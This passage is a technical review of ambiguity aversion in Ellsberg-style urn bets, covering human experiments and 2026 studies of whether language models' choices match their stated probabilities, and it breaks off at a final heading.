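In the first experiment, 55 students answered 30 questions on topics such as history or sports. Each question had four possible answers, and the students rated their confidence in the one they picked, from 25% for a pure guess to 100%. For half the questions, they then chose between betting on their answer and betting on a lottery with the same chance of winning as their stated confidence. A student who was 75% confident could bet on being right or on drawing a chip numbered 75 or lower from a bag of 100.

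The students were not indifferent between the two bets, as someone who maximizes expected utility and reports their credence accurately should be. Nor did they prefer the lottery at every level of confidence short of certainty, as ambiguity-averse students should when only the lottery has known odds.

| Stated confidence | Paid students: share of choices for own answer | Unpaid students: share of choices for own answer |
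|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | 29% | 22% |
| Between 50% and 75% | 42% | 43% |
| 75% or more | 55% | 69% |

Random errors in the ratings would produce the opposite pattern. The highest ratings would be too high on average, so the lotteries based on them would be the better bets. The students were also overconfident. The paid group's confidence averaged 60%, but they got only 47% of the answers right.

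Heath and Tversky repeated the experiment with a lottery whose chance of winning was 6% higher than the student's stated confidence. At a stated confidence of 75%, students still chose to bet on their own answer in 70% of responses. Anyone who makes that choice has a matching probability above their stated probability, so their judgment-choice gap is negative.

Confidence and knowledge rose together in this experiment, so the students might have used the probability scale in an unusual way. The second experiment therefore asked people to rate their knowledge separately. Students predicted football games, and 100 volunteers at the 1988 Republican convention gave the probability that George Bush would carry each of 13 states. At the same stated probability, people bet on their own prediction rather than on a lottery more often when they felt they knew more about the game or the state. This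 did not help them win in the football task, where the predictions they bet on were right 64% of the time and the lotteries they chose had a 73% success rate.

The effect also appeared for predictions that people considered unlikely. In the third experiment, 108 students answered open questions, such as which film would win the Oscar for best picture. When students gave their own prediction less than an even chance, they preferred it to the lottery in 61% of cases if they rated their knowledge as high, and in 36% if they rated their knowledge as low.

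The fourth experiment used 23 students who knew a lot about either politics or football but little about the other. They stated probabilities and were rewarded for accuracy under a quadratic scoring rule. They then ranked sets of three bets with equal probabilities: a prediction from their strong subject, a prediction from their weak subject and a lottery. The average ranks were 1.64 for the strong subject, 2.12 for the lottery and 2.23 for the weak subject. Both predictions were ambiguous, so a general dislike of ambiguity can't explain why the lottery ranked between them.

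Heath and Tversky explain these results with the competence hypothesis, the idea that people prefer to bet where they feel knowledgeable. A football fan can take credit for a correct prediction and call a wrong one an upset. Someone who knows little about football gets no credit for a lucky guess and may look ignorant after a wrong one. The unknown urn makes people feel ignorant because somebody could know its mix and they don't. They may then avoid the bet even if they sincerely give red a probability of 0.5.

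Competence is probably only part of the explanation. Moore and colleagues (2010) separated competence from ambiguity in three experiments and found strong evidence that each had its own effect.

### Prices for both sides of a bet

People may understate or overstate their probabilities depending on how much they know. Heath and Tversky's fifth experiment avoided this problem by asking only for prices. Sixty-eight students stated the sure amount they considered worth as much as a bet that paid $15 if a proposition was true. For example, half priced a bet that the air distance from New York to San Francisco was more than 2,500 miles, and half priced a bet that it was less.

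A low probability for one side of a question means a high probability for the other, as with the two colours in an urn. Yet the students priced both sides of a familiar question higher than both sides of an unfamiliar one. The average price was $7.12 for familiar questions, $5.96 for unfamiliar ones and $7 for a coin toss.

| Proposition | Median price if true pays | Median price if false pays |
|---|---|---|
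| More than 85% of Stanford undergraduates live on campus | $7.50 | $10 |
| More than 70% of undergraduates at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas live on campus | $3 | $7 |

If prices depend only on probability, the first column implies that the Stanford proposition is more likely to be true than the Las Vegas one, and the second implies that it is also more likely to be false. This pattern appeared in five of the 12 pairs of questions, and the reverse appeared in none. Each price came from different students, so the comparison is between groups.

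The experiment rules out fixed beliefs as an explanation, but not suspicion. A student who thought the experimenter had chosen the 70% figure to trick people would pay less for either side of the bet, and would probably worry more about being tricked on Las Vegas than on Stanford.

### Predicting a price from a probability

Fox and Tversky tested whether stated probabilities could predict bets. Their subjects priced lotteries with known chances and tickets that paid if a given team, division or conference won the 1995 professional basketball championship. They also stated the probability of each result. A separate task measured the subjects' risk aversion.

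Under their two-stage theory, someone who gives a team a probability of 0.2 should value a ticket on it as much as a known 0.2 chance of the same prize, so the judgment-choice gap should be zero.

The results fitted this account and conflicted with expected utility. Suppose a person prices a separate ticket for each team that could win. Exactly one ticket will pay, so a risk-averse person who maximizes expected utility should never value the tickets at more than the prize in total. More generally, such a person's prices for the parts of an event should not add up to more than their price for the whole event, but the subjects' prices did.

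In a second study, all subjects learned about a simulated economy from the same information. When they divided the possible results into two events, their probabilities added up to nearly 1 and their prices were consistent with the rule. When they divided the same results more finely, both the probabilities and the prices added up to too much. The same error appeared in their judgments and their bets, which is good evidence that the two were connected.

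Fox and Tversky's results can be consistent with Heath and Tversky's. Stated probabilities may predict how people rank and price bets on basketball, even if people who feel ignorant about basketball would pay less for all of those bets. An Ellsberg test compares bets on two sources of uncertainty, so a person's stated probability of 0.5 for each urn is a less reliable guide to their choice than Fox and Tversky's results alone would suggest.

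### Tests of suspicion

Heath and Tversky cite a 1986 experiment in which Curley, Yates and Abrams found that people avoided the unknown urn more when they expected others to see its contents. Fear of embarrassment explains this more easily than suspicion that the urn is rigged, since a suspicious person should, if anything, feel safer when rigging would be exposed.

Letting people choose the winning colour makes rigging harder, because the experimenter can't know in advance which colour to leave out. Jabarian and Lazarus included such a bet in an online experiment with 708 Americans, reported in *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox* (2023). On average, the subjects still valued a draw from the known urn more than one from the unknown urn.

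Heath and Tversky also removed the opportunity for rigging in a question about a randomly selected stock. The 184 subjects could guess whether its price would rise or fall the next day, or whether it had risen or fallen the day before. Either guess paid $5 if correct. Neither bet had known odds, but 67% preferred to bet on the next day. One difference between the bets is that other people already knew what had happened the day before.

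This difference is central to the economist Daniel Chen's argument in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?* Avoiding a deal is usually wise when the other side knows more, and people may apply this habit to the urn because the experimenter knows what is in it. Chen reviews several attempts to remove the experimenter's advantage, which had mixed results. Oechssler and Roomets filled an urn by dropping balls through a field of nails, which volunteers had hammered in without knowing why. Most subjects still avoided ambiguity, at about the usual rate. Chen objects that the instructions said the aim was to make the contents unpredictable, which may have prompted people to avoid that urn. In a 2020 study by Li and others, fellow subjects filled the urn, and the aversion was absent.

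In Chen's own experiments, other participants also determined the ambiguous outcome. In the first, 418 people in 16 sessions each picked one of two symbols, such as a heart or a smiley, to send to the others. Participants could bet on heads or tails of a fair coin, or on which symbol the others in their session picked more often. They bet on the symbols more often than on the coin in 14 of the 16 sessions.

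The second experiment had 146 participants in five sessions. Each participant's urn contained one ball for every other person in the session, marked with the symbol that person had sent. The computer drew one ball. Participants bet on a symbol or on a coin, and a correct bet paid €4. About 60% bet on a symbol.

After the bet, participants estimated the share of balls carrying each symbol. Those who gave a larger share to the symbol they favoured were more likely to have bet on the urn. Chen notes that the estimates were unpaid and came after the bet, so people may have raised them to justify their choices.

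These beliefs make it hard to tell how much ambiguity aversion remained. A participant who expected one symbol to be more common could bet on it and expect better odds than the coin's. They would often have been right, since the more common symbol made up 57% to 70% of the choices in each session. Someone who mildly disliked ambiguity might still have chosen the urn for its better odds.

Chen concludes that very few people, if any, are averse to ambiguity to an economically meaningful extent. This conclusion is too strong, because about 40% chose the coin. An expected-utility maximizer would choose the coin only if they considered the symbols equally likely and broke the tie in its favour. The experiments do suggest that people's avoidance of the usual urn depends partly on who filled it.

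### Two draws from the same urn

Jabarian and Lazarus's main experiment used a bet with no winning colour. The known urn holds 50 red and 50 blue balls, and the unknown urn holds red and blue balls in an unknown mix. Two balls are drawn from the same urn, with the first going back before the second draw, and the bet pays $3 if they match. If the share of red balls is *x*, the chance of a match is

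*x*² + (1 − *x*)² = ½ + 2(*x* − ½)².

The squared term can't be negative, so the chance is at least 0.5 for every mix. It is 0.52 if 60% of the balls are red and 0.625 if 75% are red. For someone who considers every mix equally likely, it is about 0.67.

Every possible mix in the unknown urn gives at least a 0.5 chance of winning, so the average chance is also at least 0.5, whatever someone believes about the mix. Beliefs about the mix therefore give no reason to prefer the known urn. Someone who expects few red balls should expect more blue ones and gains from them, and a cheat filling the urn can do no more harm than making the colours even. A maxmin chooser who considers only possible mixes never strictly prefers the known urn. A smooth chooser prefers the unknown urn unless it is certain that the mix is even.

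Nevertheless, 44.6% of subjects valued the bet on the known urn more highly. Jabarian and Lazarus inferred this from price lists, which subjects completed twice for each gamble, rather than from direct choices. Noise in the prices could have placed some subjects in this group, so the averages are stronger evidence. The average price was 109.6 cents for the known urn and 101.0 cents for the unknown one, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

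A belief about the draws, rather than the mix, could explain the preference. The subject would have to think that drawing one colour makes the other more likely on the next draw. Suppose a subject believes that the mix is even but thinks there is a 16% chance that someone will remove every ball of the first colour before the second draw. The chance of a match is then 42%, the same as the suspicious chooser's chance of winning a one-ball bet. Jabarian and Lazarus give the extreme case, a subject who is sure that two draws from the unknown urn will always differ. Such a belief satisfies Savage's axioms but contradicts the description of the bet.

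Some simpler misunderstandings do not have this effect. If subjects forget that the first ball goes back, the chance of a match is slightly lower, but an even mix still gives the lowest chance. If they think the unknown urn gets a new mix before the second draw, chosen independently in the same way, the chance of a match is ½ + 2(*m* − ½)², where *m* is the expected share of red, and this is never below 0.5.

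Jabarian and Lazarus tested whether subjects believed that someone changes the unknown urn in response to the first ball. They asked one group to price two bets that each used both urns. Such a change could hurt a subject who drew from the known urn first and the unknown urn second, but not one who drew in the reverse order, because the second ball would then come from the known urn. The subjects gave the two bets similar prices, with no significant difference, so there is no sign that this belief was common.

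Jabarian and Lazarus conclude that people dislike ambiguity itself, even when it can only help them. They argue that subjects understood the two-ball bet, because 147 of 179 correctly ranked three urns with increasingly uneven mixes. On average, these subjects valued the bet at 99 cents when the urn held between 40 and 60 red balls out of 100, and at 208 cents when it held at least 95. But subjects could easily see that two balls from a nearly all-red urn will probably match without realizing that a 60:40 mix is better than an even one.

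Other prices suggest that many subjects had only a loose idea of the odds. One group priced a bet on drawing three matching balls from the known urn. The bet wins a quarter of the time and pays 75 cents on average, but the group's average price was 97.7 cents.

Complexity also explains some of the difference. Subjects valued a bet on one ball drawn from the known urn, with a colour of their choice, at 118.1 cents on average, 17.1 cents more than the two-ball bet on the unknown urn. About half of this difference, 8.5 cents, is the gap between the one-ball and two-ball bets on the known urn, although both have a 0.5 chance of winning and neither is ambiguous.

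Asking subjects how likely they were to win would have helped explain their choices. A subject who gave the unknown urn a 0.4 chance of a match would have misjudged the odds or distrusted the draws. If a subject gave it a 0.6 chance and still valued the known urn more highly, that would be much better evidence of a dislike of ambiguity itself.

### A dominated plan

In the experiment by Kuzmics and colleagues, most subjects chose a dominated plan, one that another plan would beat for any mix of the two colours. Thirteen of the 27 subjects chose the most common such plan, which was to bet on green if both preliminary draws were green, on yellow if both were yellow, and on white from the known urn if there was one of each. These subjects evidently treated the draws as information about the mix. When the draws gave them no reason to favour either colour, they took a known 0.49 chance of winning.

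The mistake cost them very little. If the share of green balls is ω, the draws differ with probability 2ω(1 − ω). The better plan then wins half the time instead of 49% of the time, so it raises the overall chance of winning by

2ω(1 − ω) × 0.01.

This is at most 0.005, or 5 cents on average for a $10 prize. Many subjects leaned towards the known urn, but even a very weak preference would produce this result.

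Explanations can also change people's choices. Jabarian and Lazarus describe an earlier version of the study in which subjects watched two videos. One presented the argument that choosing the colour by coin toss gives better odds than the known urn, and the other presented the argument that nothing follows about the odds once a person has picked a colour. After watching both, fewer subjects chose a dominated option when they could commit to a coin toss, but more did when they couldn't. Kuzmics and colleagues attribute the dominated choices to misunderstanding. Jabarian and Lazarus suggest that the subjects may have been following what they took to be the experimenter's advice. Either explanation implies that these choices did not reflect a settled preference.

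### How often people avoid the unknown urn

Oechssler and Roomets (2015) surveyed 39 Ellsberg-type experiments and found, according to Kuzmics and colleagues, that on average slightly more than half of the subjects were ambiguity averse. Chen reports that 80% of subjects in a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky still avoided ambiguity after the researchers told them about the Ellsberg paradox.

Fox and Tversky (1995), in *Ambiguity aversion and comparative ignorance*, found that ambiguity aversion seemed to disappear when each person evaluated only one of the two urn bets instead of comparing them. A matching probability always requires a comparison, so it may overstate how much ambiguity would affect someone who considers an ambiguous bet alone.

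These figures are shares of people, so they are not directly comparable with how often a single language model picks the known urn. A model that picks it in 55% of runs may have almost no preference between the urns, but a human rate of 55% could come from a population in which some people always avoid the unknown urn and others never do.

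## Language models choosing between known and unknown urns

Three papers from 2026 describe urn bets by language models. None compares the bets with a stated probability, so they provide evidence only about choices.

### Bets on red only

*Sparks of Rationality* ran the most direct test. Its prompt offers two urns of 50 balls. The "Known urn (50/50)" holds 25 red balls and 25 black ones, and the "Unknown urn" has an unspecified ratio of red to black. Drawing a red ball from either urn pays the same prize, for example $30, and a black ball pays nothing. The model has to answer with the text of one of the options. The study varied the prize and the wording, and listed the urns in random order.

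The researchers tested Llama 3.1, two sizes of Qwen3 and two versions of Olmo3-7B, all open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters. Olmo3-7B Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, Olmo3-7B Instruct answers directly, and Qwen3 can do either. Most models chose the known urn nearly every time. The researchers describe this as far stronger ambiguity aversion than people typically show.

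Olmo3-7B Instruct's choices mostly followed the order of the options, which made it look like an exception that was neutral between the urns. When the order is random, a model that always picks the same position takes the known urn in about half of the trials, and so does an indifferent model that picks at random. Separating the trials by order distinguishes the two, because the first model takes the known urn 100% of the time in one order and 0% in the other, while the second takes it about 50% of the time in both.

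### Why near-total avoidance is hard to interpret

The two options have the same expected value only if the model gives red a probability of 0.5 in the unknown urn. The researchers describe the options as matched, but the prompt never asks for that probability. A model with a pessimistic prior, such as 0.45 for red, would have good reason to choose the known urn. A bet on black could have revealed this pessimism, but the test paid only for red.

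For a model whose credence is exactly 0.5, the two urns are tied, but the prompt doesn't offer indifference as an answer. The separate tests of rationality axioms did allow the answer "Indifferent", and Qwen3-8B gave it for a choice between $100 today and $105 tomorrow. In the urn task, it had to pick an urn, and a label containing "50/50" might be enough to determine its choice. Making the known urn slightly worse would have removed the tie.

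Other results in the same paper make these explanations more plausible. The researchers offered Qwen3-4B a choice between a sure amount and a gamble with stated odds, whose expected value was 5% to 15% above or below the sure amount. With reasoning enabled, the model switched sharply to the gamble at about the point where it became the more valuable option. A credence of 0.45 makes the unknown urn worth 10% less than the known one, and if the model is equally sensitive when comparing urns, that small difference is enough to make it avoid the unknown urn almost entirely.

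When models answered without reasoning, their choices often barely changed with the value of the gamble. If such a model picks the known urn, its choice may therefore have little to do with the odds.

The rate is also a poor measure of how strong the preference is. The researchers always took the model's most probable next token, so the same prompt always produced the same answer. Suppose a model that answers directly gives the known urn a probability of 51% and the unknown urn 49%. It would choose the known urn every time under this method, but only about half the time if the researchers sampled its answers at a temperature of 1. A rate near 100% shows that the model makes the same choice when the wording, order and prize change, but it is not comparable with the percentage of people who choose the known urn.

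Varying the prize could in principle separate tie-breaking from the other explanations. If a model's credence in winning from the unknown urn is 0.45, the known urn is worth $1.50 more when the prize is $30 and $5 more when it is $100. A noisy chooser should therefore pick the known urn more often as the prize grows. A tie-breaker's rate should stay flat, because the two urns are worth the same to it at every prize. But a rate already close to 100% has little room to rise. Even a clear rise would not distinguish pessimism from ambiguity aversion, because an ambiguity-averse model with a matching probability of 0.45 would show the same pattern.

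### Making the models sad

Studies of people have found that sadness weakens ambiguity aversion. The researchers tried to reproduce this effect by telling the model to act as if it were sad and, separately, by adding a vector associated with sadness to its internal activations while it wrote its answer.

The instruction made Qwen3-4B choose the known urn slightly more often. The vector made Qwen3-4B and Olmo3-7B Think choose it less often, as in people. Qwen3-8B's choices were erratic. In Qwen3-4B, the vector reduced avoidance of the unknown urn most when the prize was large. A fixed shortfall in P(red) predicts the reverse, because it lowers the expected payout by more when the prize is larger.

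The fall towards 50% could reflect a move towards neutrality, as the researchers interpret it, or a model that has started to answer at random. Strong vectors did make Qwen3-4B less sensitive to expected value in the gambles with stated odds, which is consistent with random answering. A known urn with only 10 winning balls would also help distinguish the two explanations, because a model answering at random would still pick it half the time.

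### Bets on both colours

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, asked models to bet on black as well as red. They collected their data in 2024 from twelve models that are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. Each urn held 100 balls, and the prize was $20. The model first chose between betting on red from the known urn (R1) and from the unknown urn (R2), then made the same choice for black (B1 or B2).

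The experiment collected 100 responses from each model at a temperature of 0.5. The four large benchmark models, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B, chose the known urn for both colours in every response.

These choices are inconsistent with every fixed prior only if the preferences are strict, and the prompt again had no option for indifference. Bini and colleagues classify the pattern as human-like and irrational, but a model that maximized expected utility could also produce it if it was indifferent in both choices and picked the known urn each time.

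The known urn also came first in both questions, so a model that always chose the first option would give the same answers.

The four large models are unlikely to have a general habit of choosing the first option. In another question, they chose between a gamble, listed first, and a sure amount with the same expected value, once for gains and once for losses. All four took the sure amount for gains in every response, and Llama 3 70B also took it for losses. The models could still favor the first option only in ties, where position bias tends to be strongest.

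Both urn questions were also in the same prompt, and the model answered them in a single reply. The model was instructed to treat the scenarios as completely separate, but a model that was pessimistic about red might have chosen the known urn for that reason and then repeated its answer.

| Explanation | *Sparks of Rationality*: red only, random order | Bini and colleagues: both colours, known urn first |
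|---|---|---|
| Fixed pessimism about red | Fits | Fits only if the second answer copies the first |
| Bet-dependent suspicion | Fits | Fits |
| Ties go to the known urn | Fits | Fits |
| Always choosing the first option | Does not fit | Fits the urn answers, but not the other question |
| Textbook answer | Fits | Fits |
| Ambiguity aversion | Fits | Fits |

The two experiments tested different models, so the two columns together don't show that models avoid the unknown urn for both colours whatever the order. The closest pair is Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, but even these two versions may behave differently.

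Bini and colleagues also told the models to act as rational investors. One version of the prompt added a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings on human errors in risky choice, with an instruction to avoid those errors. On three questions about such errors, adding the summary and warning lowered rational answers by about 29 percentage points compared with the rational-investor instruction alone. Human-like answers rose by about 20 points, although the evidence for the rise was weaker. The summary may have led the models to copy the errors it described, despite the warning. If so, descriptions of Ellsberg's paradox in their training text could have a similar effect, but Bini and colleagues didn't test this with the urns.

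### What "confidence" measures

Bini and colleagues used a template in which the model makes a choice for each colour and also gives a confidence level between 0 and 1, an explanation of fewer than 50 words, and a label for its reasoning as mainly intuitive or mainly analytical.

The confidence level refers to the choice of bet, not to the draw, though it is easy to mistake for a stated probability. If a model picks R1 with a confidence of 0.9, that number is its stated confidence that R1 is the better bet, not R1's chance of winning, which is 50% because the urn is half red. The number also implies nothing definite about the share of red balls in the unknown urn. A confidence of 0.5 would be especially misleading because it would probably mean that the model had no clear preference between the urns, but it would look the same as a P(red) of 0.5.

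If a model chose R1 and B1 with a confidence of about 0.5 each time, it would be more plausible that the model was breaking a tie. Bini and colleagues analyse confidence across all six of their questions about preferences, which also cover topics such as losses and delayed payments. They found that answers with a confidence above 0.9 were less often human-like, but this doesn't show how confident the models were about the urns.

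A "Probability" field in the urn question would have provided a P(red) to compare with the bet, although both would have come from the same context. Two of the questions about beliefs use the same template, with "Probability" in place of "Choice" and "Confidence" as a separate field. One of them asks for the chance that a fair coin will land tails after it has just landed heads, and all four large models answered correctly in all 100 responses.

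Without that number, the paper's main finding doesn't establish a gap between judgment and choice. Bini and colleagues report that larger and newer models gave more rational answers about beliefs and more human-like answers about preferences. These answers came from different questions about different events, so they don't show that such models have accurate beliefs about the urn and avoid it anyway. The paper also classifies the urn question in advance as one about preferences, even though a suspicious model would avoid the unknown urn because of its beliefs.

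### Inferring beliefs from choices

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) examines how far a more elaborate analysis of many choices can recover a model's beliefs. Like *From Insurance to Urns*, it includes urn gambles for GPT-4o and Claude but no test of ambiguity aversion.

In its statistical model, the chooser maximizes expected utility with some noise. The chance of choosing a gamble is proportional to

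e^(α × expected utility of the gamble),

where α measures how closely choices follow expected utility. If α is zero, the chooser picks at random. As α grows, the chooser picks the best gamble more and more reliably. Each expected utility depends in turn on the chooser's beliefs and on the utility it gives each prize.

Helzner found that choices without stated odds gave fairly precise estimates of α in simulations but said little about beliefs and utilities, because the two can compensate for each other. For example, suppose a model is indifferent between winning $3 if a ball is red and winning $2 if it is black. Let $0 have utility 0 and $3 have utility 1. Then

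P(red) = (1 − P(red)) × *u*($2).

If P(red) is 0.4, *u*($2) is about 0.67. If P(red) is 1/3, *u*($2) is 0.5. Both combinations fit the choice equally well.

Gambles with stated odds should help, because beliefs about the urn do not affect their value. If the same model is also indifferent between $2 for sure and a known two-thirds chance of $3, then *u*($2) is 2/3 and P(red) must be 0.4. Helzner shows that adding such gambles can in principle identify the utilities, if the gambles are varied enough.

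In 100 simulated experiments, replacing 25 of the 50 choices without stated odds with 25 that had them reduced the uncertainty about utilities by only about 0.8%. Helzner did not choose the gambles to be as informative as possible, so a better design might reduce it more.

The bets in the other two papers avoid this trade-off because they have only two prizes, but they still do not separate belief from attitude to ambiguity.

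More data alone would not have recovered the language models' beliefs in Helzner's own urn task. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet first wrote a short assessment of each gamble's probabilities and ambiguity, then chose between gambles based on these assessments. Helzner converted each assessment into 32 numbers to estimate beliefs. With 30 gambles, choices can determine at most 29 independent differences in expected utility, but the part of the statistical model that represents beliefs has 96 free parameters. Many different sets of beliefs therefore fit the same choices, however often the language models repeat them.

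This flexibility also explains why the analysis could miss ambiguity aversion. If a model avoided the most ambiguous gambles because it disliked unknown odds, the analysis could treat it as believing that those gambles were less likely to pay. The 32 numbers allow beliefs to vary in any way from one gamble to another, so the estimated probabilities of red and black in the same urn need not add up to 1. Asking the model to state each probability as a number would distinguish a dislike of unknown odds from a belief that the gambles are less likely to pay, if the model uses the same probabilities when it chooses.

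## Language-model experiments that recorded a probability and a decision

Unlike the urn studies, some experiments recorded both a probability and a decision, for events such as a diagnosis or the result of a survey. None of them offered a bet with known odds as the alternative, so they can't measure ambiguity aversion, but they can show how closely a model's choices relate to the probabilities it states.

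### Two tests on medical decisions

Yamin and colleagues gave models short descriptions of patients. In one context, the model stated the probability that the patient had a certain condition. In another, it said whether it could make a decision about the patient, and what it would decide if it had to. The researchers classified these answers as diagnosing the condition, ruling it out, or deferring. Two of the four tasks, on structural heart disease and diabetes, used real data. The other two, on fever and infant colic, used probability networks built by an expert in paediatric medicine. Each task had 200 cases, with five repetitions.

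The utility a model assigns to avoiding a wrong diagnosis is unknown. A model that defers at a stated probability of 0.6 may be reporting its actual belief and deferring because it assigns errors a large negative utility. Yamin and colleagues therefore looked for two properties that the answers should have whatever the model's utilities are.

First, the decision should add no information about the outcome beyond the stated probability. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 0.3 chance of heart disease and diagnoses it in 50 of them. If 20 of those 50 have the disease and only 10 of the others do, the model must have used information in its decisions that it left out of its stated probabilities.

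The second property is that choices should move in one direction as the stated probability rises. For a yes-or-no decision, this means the share of yes answers should never fall. With three actions, how deferrals should change is less obvious, so the researchers sorted the stated probabilities into five bins and looked for any relative values of the actions that would make the choices move consistently from bin to bin.

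All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test, and recalibrating the stated probabilities didn't help. To see how serious the failures were, the researchers predicted each patient's true condition from the stated probability alone, then added the model's decision as a second predictor and measured how much the squared error fell.

| Model | Average fall in error (95% interval) | Tasks with clearly monotone choices |
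|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% (−1.2% to 13.5%) | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% (1.3% to 8.5%) | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% (−4.8% to 15.1%) | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% (6.1% to 24.3%) | 2 of 4 |

The results differed greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. In five of the 16 combinations, adding the decision reduced the error by less than 1% or increased it, but for Llama on diabetes it reduced the error by about 30%. Only one combination, Llama on fever, clearly violated the second property. Six others are not counted as clearly monotone in the table, but their data were consistent with choices that stayed flat between some bins.

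Yamin and colleagues also repeated the probability question with a warning that they would score the answer by its squared error. The answers of GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 changed about as much as they did between repetitions of the original prompt. Llama's answers typically changed by 0.22, compared with a spread of 0.10 between repetitions. Adding the same warning to the urn question could show whether a stated 0.5 depends on how the prompt describes the scoring.

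### What the tests could show about an urn

The first test requires many cases with similar stated probabilities but different decisions, along with the true outcome of each. An unknown urn that the prompt always describes in the same words is only one case. Every model passes on it because the description gives no information about which ball will be drawn, so no model's bets can predict the draw.

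The test becomes useful if the urns differ. An experimenter could fill 200 urns in different ways and show the model ten draws from each. In separate contexts, the model would state P(red) for an urn and choose between betting on red from that urn and betting on red from an urn whose contents are known. Suppose it always states 0.5 but bets mainly on the urns that produced mostly red balls. It would fail the test, because its bets would help predict the next draw while its stated probability would not. That would be good evidence that 0.5 is a stock answer and that the model bets according to some other estimate.

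An ambiguity-averse model can pass this test. Suppose a prompt describes 100 urns as half red. Someone filled another 100 by tossing a coin for each ball, but the prompt doesn't reveal their mix or how they were filled. A model might state a 0.5 probability of red for every urn but accept bets on red only for the first 100. Red comes up about half the time in both groups, so the model's decisions don't help predict the outcome, and it passes. If someone had removed red balls from the second 100, the model's refusals would predict black, and it would fail. The test therefore detects a model's suspicion about the urns only when that suspicion is correct.

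Yamin and colleagues prove that both properties hold for a wide class of agents that approximately maximize expected utility. The class includes some agents that are averse to ambiguity about utility. Such an agent might not know how harmful a missed diagnosis is, and so act on the worst case, while still having a single probability that the patient is ill. The proof doesn't cover the maxmin chooser at the urn, who has a range of probabilities for the event itself.

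Yamin and colleagues also prove a converse. If a model's answers have both properties, some approximately rational agent who actually holds the stated beliefs would behave the same way. They caution that this is closer to failing to disprove the stated belief than to confirming it. A model could even pass while overstating all its probabilities, provided it kept them in the same order. For example, a model might have a credence of 0.42 in red and bet accordingly, but always write 0.5 for that credence. The written number still carries the same information, and the bets still rise with it. This model has a judgment-choice gap of 0.08 and no aversion to ambiguity.

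### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treated the stated probability as one imperfect measurement among several. They used 500 cases for each of three questions: whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in Werewolf (a game in which players try to identify opponents with hidden roles) was a werewolf, and whether one version of a survey experiment would produce a higher average result than another.

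The model gave 16 answers for each case. Three were judgments of likelihood, expressed as a number, a probability range and a phrase such as "somewhat likely". The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to screen the patient or accept a bet on the disease.

The analysis assumes that a single hidden number, *z*, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. Smolin and Wilder call it the latent belief. The written probability equals *z* on average, and each decision follows

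log odds of yes = α + β × logit(*z*),

where logit(*z*) is the natural logarithm of *z*/(1 − *z*) and β is positive. The values of α and β can differ from one decision to another, but *z* can't. If a model's answers had little in common, no value of *z* would predict them well.

Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β on some cases and used them to make predictions on new ones. They inferred *z* from the three likelihood judgments to predict the 13 decisions, and inferred it from the decisions to predict the judgments. They measured accuracy by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the prediction puts in the right order. Guessing would give 0.5. For the most capable of the nine models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variance. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

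For the strongest models, the analysis also ranked cases almost perfectly when the researchers fitted it to two domains and tested it on the third, or fitted it to two wordings of the decision and tested it on the third.

For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined, where performance is the amount by which concordance exceeds 0.5. For example, if the other answers together had a concordance of 0.90, the stated probability alone would have a concordance above 0.86. This makes it less plausible that a capable model's stated probabilities are unrelated to its choices.

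It is less clear how far this applies to the urn, because the models had evidence about each patient or player that differed between cases. An urn with no given composition offers no such evidence, so a model that reports its beliefs about patients well could still answer 0.5 by rote about the urn. High concordance also doesn't rule out a gap between judgment and choice, because a model that bets only when its stated probability is at least 0.1 above the break-even point can still make bets that are perfectly predictable from its stated probabilities.

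Smolin and Wilder also tried giving each case two hidden numbers, which did not noticeably improve the predictions. A smooth chooser's bets depend on both the average and the spread of the possible chances, so a second number might have captured differences in ambiguity. But the cases were not designed to vary in ambiguity while keeping the probability fixed, so the lack of improvement is only weak evidence that the models ignored ambiguity.

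### A higher threshold for bets

Twelve of the 13 decisions came in matched sets, in which the researchers described the same choice as a rule about probability, as a bet and as a trade-off between two kinds of error. If a bet gains *r* points when an event with probability *p* happens and loses one point when it doesn't, its expected value is positive when *p* × *r* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means *p* is above 1/(*r* + 1).

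| Act if the probability is at least | Bet: gain if right, loss if wrong | Cost of a missed case, relative to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 2 points, 1 point | 2 times |
| 20% | 4 points, 1 point | 4 times |
| 10% | 9 points, 1 point | 9 times |
| 5% | 19 points, 1 point | 19 times |

The fitted threshold is the value of *z* at which the model answers yes half the time. Setting the log odds to zero gives logit(*z*) = −α/β. A model that maximizes expected points should have the same threshold in all three versions. Weaker models often had a higher threshold for the bet, so they needed a stronger belief to accept it than to follow an equivalent rule. This difference had largely disappeared in the strongest models.

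The lowest odds in the experiment were two to one, but the same formula applies to an even bet, which gains or loses one point and should have a threshold of 0.5. Suppose a model's threshold for even bets on the unknown urn is 0.6, with β = 5 and α = −2.03.

| Latent belief that the bet wins | Share of even bets accepted |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 0.6 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 90% |

When this model assigns red and black a probability of 0.5 each, it declines an even bet on either colour 88% of the time. Its behaviour is coherent in the sense that a single belief predicts both its stated probability and its bets, and it bets more often as that belief gets stronger.

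The earlier source function, 0.84*P*, would also produce a threshold near 0.6, because an even bet looks fair only at a belief of 0.5/0.84 ≈ 0.595. But the suspicious chooser, who assumes a 16% chance that the bet is rigged, has the same threshold. Smolin and Wilder's analysis puts the latent belief on the same scale as the event's stated probability, like P(red), so distrust of whoever offers the bet would appear as a higher betting threshold. The rule about probability involves no opponent to distrust.

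Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could also raise the threshold. Declining a bet in their experiment gives zero points for certain, so a risk-averse model might also decline an even bet on a coin. An urn experiment can remove this explanation by replacing the certain zero with a bet for the same prizes on a known urn. It could also measure the threshold for each urn separately and compare the two.

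### Bets on the wrong side

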